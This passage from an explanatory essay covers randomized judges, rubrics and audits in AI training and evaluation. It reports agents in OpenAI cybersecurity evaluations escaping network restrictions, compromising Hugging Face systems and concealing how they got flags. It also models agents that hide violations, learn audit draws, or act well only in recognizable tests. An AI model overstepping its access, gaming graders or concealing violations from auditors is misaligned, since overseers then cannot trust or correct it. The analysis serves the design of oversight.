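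The resulting system, Rubric-ARM, gained an average of 4.7% on benchmarks of judging accuracy, and policies trained with it also improved. Neither result separates out resistance to hacking, and Liu and colleagues found that judging accuracy predicts that resistance poorly. The rubric writer and judge stop learning before they score a policy. The writer may produce a new rubric for each prompt, but it draws them all from the same distribution, so the policy can adapt to that distribution's average.

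RubricArmor, by Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout), looks for hacks directly, before training, by having a model write bad responses that earn full marks. It accepts a repair to the rubric only if the bad response then loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. A record of earlier attacks helps stop later repairs from undoing earlier ones, and the search ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair.

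Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the attack matters, by measuring how often each version's rubrics picked the better of two responses:

| How the method looks for weaknesses | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| It doesn't look for any | 70.1% |
| It tries to exploit the rubric but writes no response | 71.7% |
| It writes responses but doesn't try to exploit the rubric | 72.8% |
| It writes responses that try to exploit the rubric | 77.1% |

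Written attacks therefore seem to reveal flaws that a general review misses. But these figures again measure judging accuracy, and the attacker gets only seven rounds, while a policy gets thousands of updates. A rubric fixed once training begins could fail as Lyu and colleagues' patched judges did when the policy moved on to another blind spot.

### When an agent can find out the draw

A policy trained on average reward can't act on a draw it hasn't seen, but an agent that reasons about its grader could try to find out the draw before it acts. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were given the task of exploiting designated vulnerabilities and submitting strings called flags as proof. In July 2026, they escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

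Many of the agents already had the flags by unauthorized means. They kept attacking other systems to defeat a check on how they had obtained the flags, which the benchmark's published description had led them to expect. OpenAI's grader made no such check. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reported after an independent investigation that agents searched for exposed credentials largely to learn how the scorer worked. The prospect of oversight alone changed what the agents did, but much of the change was an effort at concealment.

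Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use this incident to examine when random audits would work. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and decides how much to conceal if it picks the unauthorized one. The provider commits to a lottery over evaluators and sets the sanctions. Rare random audits can then deter every type of agent under three conditions:

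- Evidence of the violation survives concealment.
- The agent can't learn the draw before it acts.
- The provider can make the sanction larger than the loss of the task's reward.

The required audit rate depends on the agent's most profitable way to conceal. For each level of concealment,

required audit rate = (gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit finds the violation × sanction)

and the provider needs the highest of these rates. Suppose a violation gains 1 and an audit finds 90% of open violations. By spending 0.3 on concealment, the agent can reduce that figure to 10%. With a sanction of 10, an audit rate of about 11% deters open violations, but deterring concealed ones takes 70%. With a sanction of 100, 7% is enough for both. If the agent could erase all the evidence at a cost of 0.5, however, it would come out 0.5 ahead at any audit rate and any sanction.

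When the sanction is too small to deter violations, more auditing can lead to fewer detections. With a sanction of 3 and audits of 10% of cases, the agent in this example violates openly, and audits catch it 9% of the time. If the provider doubles the audit rate to 20%, it becomes worthwhile for the agent to conceal its violations, and audits catch it only 2% of the time. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen in general, and that the harm to third parties from an agent that keeps violating can also rise.

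Learning the draw creates a different problem, which larger sanctions can't solve. Suppose the agent can pay a cost c to learn whether a case is due for an audit, and then violates only when it isn't. If complying is worth 0 and the audit rate is p,

average payoff = (1 − p) × gain − c

An agent that learns the draw, at cost c, can violate only when it won't be audited. To make this strategy unprofitable, the audit rate p has to be at least 1 − c/gain. The sanction doesn't appear in this condition because the agent never gets caught. With a gain of 1 and a cost of 0.2, the provider must audit 80% of cases. If the agent couldn't learn the draw and audits caught every violation, a sanction of 100 would allow an audit rate of just over 1%. Gans and Holden prove that when the agent can learn the draw, there is a minimum audit rate that doesn't fall as the sanction grows. Rare audits with severe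 sanctions are the most vulnerable, because an agent that learns the draw will nearly always find that it can violate safely.

A provider can avoid this by making the draw only after the agent has finished, so there is nothing to discover beforehand. Gans and Holden identify two conditions that failed in the OpenAI case, the timing of the draw and the size of the sanction. The grader was fixed in advance, so it was worth learning about. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which would only deny them credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and giving up earned nothing, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it.

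Credit for stopping would have reduced the gain from cheating on those tasks. Hochberg recommends a similar reward for reporting that a task is unsolvable. Raising the sanction may be harder than the model implies. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction may not change how an agent ranks its actions, and one possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The provider in the model can also choose how risk-averse the agent is about its score. If an exploit scores 1 with one judge and 0.7 with the other, a sufficiently risk-averse agent prefers honest work that scores 0.8 with both. But if the exploit scores 0.85 with the harsher judge, no amount of risk aversion will deter the agent, unless concealing the exploit lowers the agent's payoff by more than 0.05. An agent that still uses the exploit after becoming more risk-averse will conceal it at least as much as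 before.

### Tests that look like the real task

An audit lottery hides whether anyone will check a task, and a developer could also hide whether the task is real. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who must decide whether to deploy a system that may be misaligned. The developer can't punish the system or restrict its actions, but can test it before deciding.

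The system chooses between a good action and a bad one. An aligned system always prefers the good action. In a real task, a misaligned system gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. It gets nothing if the developer doesn't deploy it. If it can recognize tests, it takes the good action in all of them and the bad one after deployment, so the tests can't distinguish it from an aligned system.

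Now suppose that the tests look exactly like the real task and that the system remembers none of its earlier choices. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. A developer can produce it by running identical copies of the system, or by resetting the system after each test. Since every task looks the same, the system has to choose the good action with the same probability γ each time. If the developer deploys it only after it passes all N tests,

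misaligned system's average payoff = γ^N × [R − (R + 1) × γ]

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is what deployment is then worth to the system. A higher γ raises the first and lowers the second. The best compromise is

γ = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1)

With R at 3, this gives:

| Number of tests | Chance of the good action on each task | Chance of passing every test |
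|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 56% | 18% |
| 10 | 68% | 2.2% |

An aligned system passes every time, so more tests separate aligned from misaligned systems almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues call this the *screening effect*. The tests also have a *disciplining effect*, because the few misaligned systems that pass take the good action in the real task more often than they would if they could tell it was not a test.

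Discipline is sometimes more valuable than screening. Suppose half of all systems are misaligned, and the developer gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. Perfect screening gives the developer 0.5 on average. But if R is 3, a misaligned system would accept deployment even if it had to behave well almost 75% of the time. Deploying the misaligned systems too, on those terms, would raise the developer's average to nearly 0.75. If a bad action instead lost the developer 10, the developer would gain from deploying a misaligned system only if it behaved well more than 91% of the time, so screening would be better.

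Screening doesn't require commitment, but getting the most out of discipline does. With commitment, screening still works if the system picks up noisy clues about whether a task is real, as long as the developer runs enough tests. Clues that identify tests with certainty would defeat it. Speculation about hidden tests became more common in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as training went on, so a developer can't assume that a model will behave the same way in tests and real tasks.

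If the system remembers its past tasks, the developer can randomize the number of tests instead. This works nearly as well as erasing the system's memory if the developer can commit to the plan and there are enough possible tests, but it achieves nothing without commitment. The system can identify its first task, so the developer must sometimes deploy it without any test to keep it uncertain whether that task is a test. A misaligned system deployed untested could take the bad action for certain, and a developer who isn't committed to the plan would rather not take that risk.

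## What randomness costs in variance, money and fairness

Randomizing the evaluator makes scores noisier. To compensate, a developer has to spend more on extra judge calls or longer training. A person who gets only one score can lose a place or a prize because of the noise.

### Where the variance comes from

Suppose a developer draws one judge at random to score a response. By the law of total variance,

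variance of the score = average variance within a judge + variance between the judges' mean scores

Suppose judge A gives the response 0.9 on average, judge B gives it 0.5, and each judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across repeated gradings. The variance within each judge is then 0.01, and the variance between the judges is 0.04.

| Method | Judge calls | Variance | Standard deviation |
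|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A every time | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| One judge at random | 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Average of two random draws | 2 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Average of both judges | 2 | 0.005 | 0.07 |

Judge A's scores vary less than those of a randomly chosen judge, but they average 0.2 above the mean of the two judges for this response, and repeated calls don't remove that gap. A developer who can afford two calls should call each judge once, because two independent random draws pick the same judge half the time.

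### Fifteen criteria out of thirty

Drawing criteria at random adds variance in the same way. If a rubric has K equally weighted criteria and the code draws m of them without replacement, then

variance of the score = (V / m) × (K − m) / (K − 1)

where V is the variance of the response's marks across the full rubric. For a response that meets a share p of the criteria, V is p(1 − p). The variance is zero when m equals K.

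Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria and the code draws 15. Response A meets 21 and response B meets 19. They differ on six criteria, four in A's favour and two in B's, so A's true lead is 2/30, or 0.067.

If both responses are scored on the same draw, the 24 criteria on which they agree cancel out. The other six give a V of 6/30 − (2/30)², or 0.196. Dividing this by 29, as in the formula, and taking the square root gives the lead a standard deviation of 0.082, which is larger than the lead itself. If each response has its own draw, the variances sum to (0.210 + 0.232) / 29, and the standard deviation is 0.123.

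| | Shared draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| A scores higher | 66% | 61% |
| Tie | 23% | 19% |
| B scores higher | 11% | 21% |
| Draws needed for the lead to be twice its standard deviation | 6 | 14 |

Averaging n independent draws divides the standard deviation by √n, but it is a poor use of money. If the judge marks each criterion in a separate call, six draws take 90 calls per response, while marking the full rubric takes 30 and eliminates this noise. Rubric Dropout also adds noise to the advantage without saving any judge calls.

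Training also averages over many prompts. If 100 prompts have the same true lead and their shared draws are independent, the average lead has a standard deviation of only 0.008.

Adding responses to the same prompt helps less. It reduces the noise from sampling only a few of the policy's possible responses, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise shrinks with the square root of the group size. But if the whole group shares one draw of criteria, enlarging the group doesn't reduce the noise from that draw.

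A verifier's own errors also tend to cluster within a group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied almost 25,000 groups of eight answers to maths problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors in a group. With k answers and a correlation of ρ,

effective number of independent answers = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Eight answers therefore average out the verifier's errors about as well as 1.7 independent answers would. If the correlation stayed the same, doubling the group to 16 would raise the equivalent number only to 1.8. Xin notes that some of the clustering may reflect how hard each problem is.

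### One random judge or the whole panel

Suppose a developer has five judges and 1,000 judge calls to estimate a policy's average score. The panel's average score varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.2, the judges' mean scores for the same response vary by 0.2, and rereading adds 0.1. The developer could use one random judge on each of 1,000 responses or all five judges on each of 200:

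variance with one random judge = (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.00009

variance with all five judges = (0.04 + 0.01 / 5) / 200 = 0.00021

The random judge gives the more precise estimate, because the panel uses most of its calls on responses that another judge has already scored. But the developer must draw a new judge for each response, because if one judge scores all 1,000, its leniency doesn't average out.

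This comparison ignores the cost of generating responses. With these figures, the panel becomes the better choice once a response costs more than 2.5 judge calls. An agent's attempt at a day-long software task costs far more than that, so it makes sense to have several judges score it. The same trade-off applies in training, where the choice is between more groups with one judge each and fewer groups with the whole panel.

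Random selection also makes it possible to include a judge that is too expensive to use every time. The gold judge in the Rubric Dropout experiments cost 20 times as much as the proxy. Running both on every response would cost 21 times as much as the proxy alone. Using the gold judge for a random one in 20 responses and the proxy for the rest would only about double the cost. But a hack that earns 1 from the proxy and 0 from the gold judge would still average 0.95, so using the gold judge this rarely would deter very little hacking.

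### What random errors do to training

Experiments with verifiers that make random mistakes give some idea of what noise costs in training. Rad and colleagues use J for the factor by which such mistakes shrink the gap in average reward between good and bad answers:

J = 1 − share of bad answers it passes − share of good answers it fails

In their model of GRPO, as long as J is above zero, a policy eventually becomes as good as it would with a perfect verifier, but it learns more slowly as J falls. At a J of 0.5, it needs roughly twice as many steps. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code also switched from improving to getting worse at zero. But training runs are limited in length. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, these policies scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the mix of errors, compared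 with 20.8 without errors.

A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Suppose the original policy is right 20% of the time and the penalty strength λ is 0.5. By the earlier formula for the best policy, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling, training with a perfect verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1 / 0.5) and raises accuracy to 65%. With a J of 0.7, the multiplier is exp(0.7 / 0.5), and accuracy stops at 50% however long training continues.

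El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result and measured the loss on two maths benchmarks, using Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty:

| Model and benchmark | No errors | 10% of bad answers passed, 20% of good ones failed | 30% of bad answers passed, 40% of good ones failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
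| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |

The losses range from almost nothing to more than half of the model's accuracy, and it isn't clear why they vary so much. Some of the loss may come from the set-up. Gupta and Joshi note that the training code omitted GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

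A developer who knows the error rates can undo part of the damage by rescaling the rewards. For Qwen3-4B at the lower error rates, this recovered 5.7 of the 12.8 points lost.

These experiments probably overstate the cost of drawing judges at random. Random mistakes add variance and lower J, while drawing one judge instead of averaging the whole panel only adds variance.

### Why a shared mistake does less harm

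Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct. If the verifier wrongly fails one of them, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update pushes the policy away from a correct answer. If the verifier wrongly fails all eight, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the policy.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared shared and separate mistakes on short Python problems with three tests each. They flipped test results with a 10% probability, and varied which results flipped together. The table shows the final share of tests passed on held-out problems, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers:

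| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every test for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Mistakes that covered the whole group did less harm with both models, though most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. When every test for a group flips, the advantages reverse their sign but keep their size. When 10% of groups are flipped, the average advantage keeps its sign and 80% of its original size. With 30% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B lost only about 2 points late in training.

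This further supports making one draw per group. Each run took about 64 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, so noise that doubled the number of steps would add the cost of about 64 more hours.

### Mistakes that repeat

Plesner and colleagues made new random flips each time a problem came up. When they used language models as judges instead, the mistakes could follow a pattern. They did only one run with each judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The small judge recognized more than 90% of passing results, so its main fault was accepting failures.

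An answer key can also contain systematic errors. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a maths model on wrong answers that the same model had produced. Earlier researchers had found that training on such a dataset did surprisingly little harm, but at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. When Zhu and Kang removed those, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 9 points lower than with correct answers, about the same as when training rewarded only the format of the answer. In a separate test with database queries, human annotators' mistakes lowered five models' scores by 5 to 12 points.

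Egashira and colleagues compared random and repeated verifier errors. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 93.5% accuracy on decimal sums with a perfect verifier and 87.4% with one that passed a random half of the wrong answers. When the verifier instead passed every answer within 10% of the correct number, the policy could learn to give approximate answers, and accuracy reached only 54.3%.

Egashira and colleagues also made one of the repeated errors less reliable. When the verifier accepted only 80% of the wrong answers that contained the word "python", instead of all of them, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Choosing between the faulty verifier and a perfect one by coin flip would have the same effect on each answer as the 50% setting. The noise did very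 little harm compared with the damage it prevented. However, the benefit came from halving the average reward for the exploit, and a coin flip would achieve that only if the other verifier was right.

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which are used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy. In one of those 44 studies, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. So when a Qwen model does well on MATH-500 despite noisy rewards, the rewards may have contributed little. The model may, for example, have already seen the benchmark's questions.

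### Rankings that change between runs

A benchmark has no long training run in which noise can average out. If one lab draws a strict judge and another draws a lenient one, their scores aren't comparable, and neither lab can reproduce the other's result without knowing which judge the other used.

Scores and rankings can vary between runs even when the judge is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes ten repeat runs of two chatbot leaderboards. No model switched between beating and losing to the baseline, and the top model stayed the same with all four judges. But two models in the middle of one leaderboard swapped places in 4 of the 10 runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had a judge score the same answers ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, so the paper recommends reading the ranking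 as broad tiers.

Ranking models takes more repeated runs when their scores are close. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how much reasoning results vary between runs, the best model beat the runner-up in 88% of head-to-head runs, and the best prompting strategy beat its runner-up in 77%. If the variation is roughly normal, averaging two runs of each model would raise the 88% to about 95%, and the strategies would need five runs each to reach the same level. Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of runs needed for the same confidence. By contrast, *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports the same order of models in every random sample of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 questions.

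Repeats can't make up for having too few questions. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate statistically. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the uncertainty about new problems by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. They give a formula for the best balance:

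best number of runs per problem = √[(variance between runs × cost of a new problem) / (variance between problems × cost of a run)]

For the typical model, the variance between runs was about a third of the variance between problems. If a new problem costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per problem is therefore about two.

Repeat marking is also more efficient when it targets close calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialized judge marked the same chemistry answers five times and changed about 3% of its verdicts. All the changes were on verdicts where the judge had estimated a 40% to 60% chance that the answer met the criterion, so rechecking only those verdicts would have caught every change.

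A benchmark can still use random judges or questions if every model gets the same draw. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, compares systems question by question, which removes the differences in difficulty that all the systems share. A benchmark's organizers can keep the draw secret until they have scored every model, then publish it so that others can check the results. To add a model later, they need a new secret draw and have to run the old models on it too.

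### Unequal scrutiny of equal cases

Random audits treat people with identical cases differently. Suppose two shopkeepers file identical, honest tax returns. One is audited and spends a week finding receipts, while the other hears nothing. The audited shopkeeper can object that nothing in the returns justifies treating them differently.

The usual reply is that both faced the same chance of an audit beforehand. If the office can't audit everyone, giving everyone an equal chance is the closest it can come to sharing the burden equally. Using a risk score isn't obviously fairer to honest people, since it can lead to the same shopkeeper being audited every year for unusual but genuine expenses.

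Equal chances of being audited don't produce equal burdens, even over many years. If each taxpayer has a 5% chance of an audit each year, about 36% will go 20 years without one, while about 8% will have three or more. A tax office could reduce this inequality by paying honest people for the time an audit takes. In some economic models, rewarding people who pass an audit also makes deterrence cheaper.

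The reply also requires the chances to actually be equal, so it doesn't justify the crackdown on brown-eyed citizens in the earlier example, even though that crackdown halves the crime rate. If officials make the draw in private, they can target people they dislike and call it chance. A public draw that anyone can check prevents this.

Random judges and criteria are harder to defend than random audits. An audit holds everyone to the same rule, so an honest person should pass unless the auditor makes a mistake. Random judges or criteria can change the result itself. If responses A and B were two applications for one scholarship, separate draws would give B the higher score 21% of the time. A lottery is a good way to choose between equally strong applicants, but here the stronger applicant could fairly complain that the full rubric would have settled the matter with a few more judge calls.

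Much of this unfairness disappears when everyone gets the same random draw. An exam board can pick topics at random to keep the questions unpredictable and still set every candidate the same paper, though some candidates will be lucky with the topics. Where candidates need different examiners, the board can have one examiner mark each script and send scripts near the pass mark to the full panel. With five examiners and 10% of scripts near the pass mark, this takes an average of 1.4 readings per script, compared with five if the full panel marked every script.
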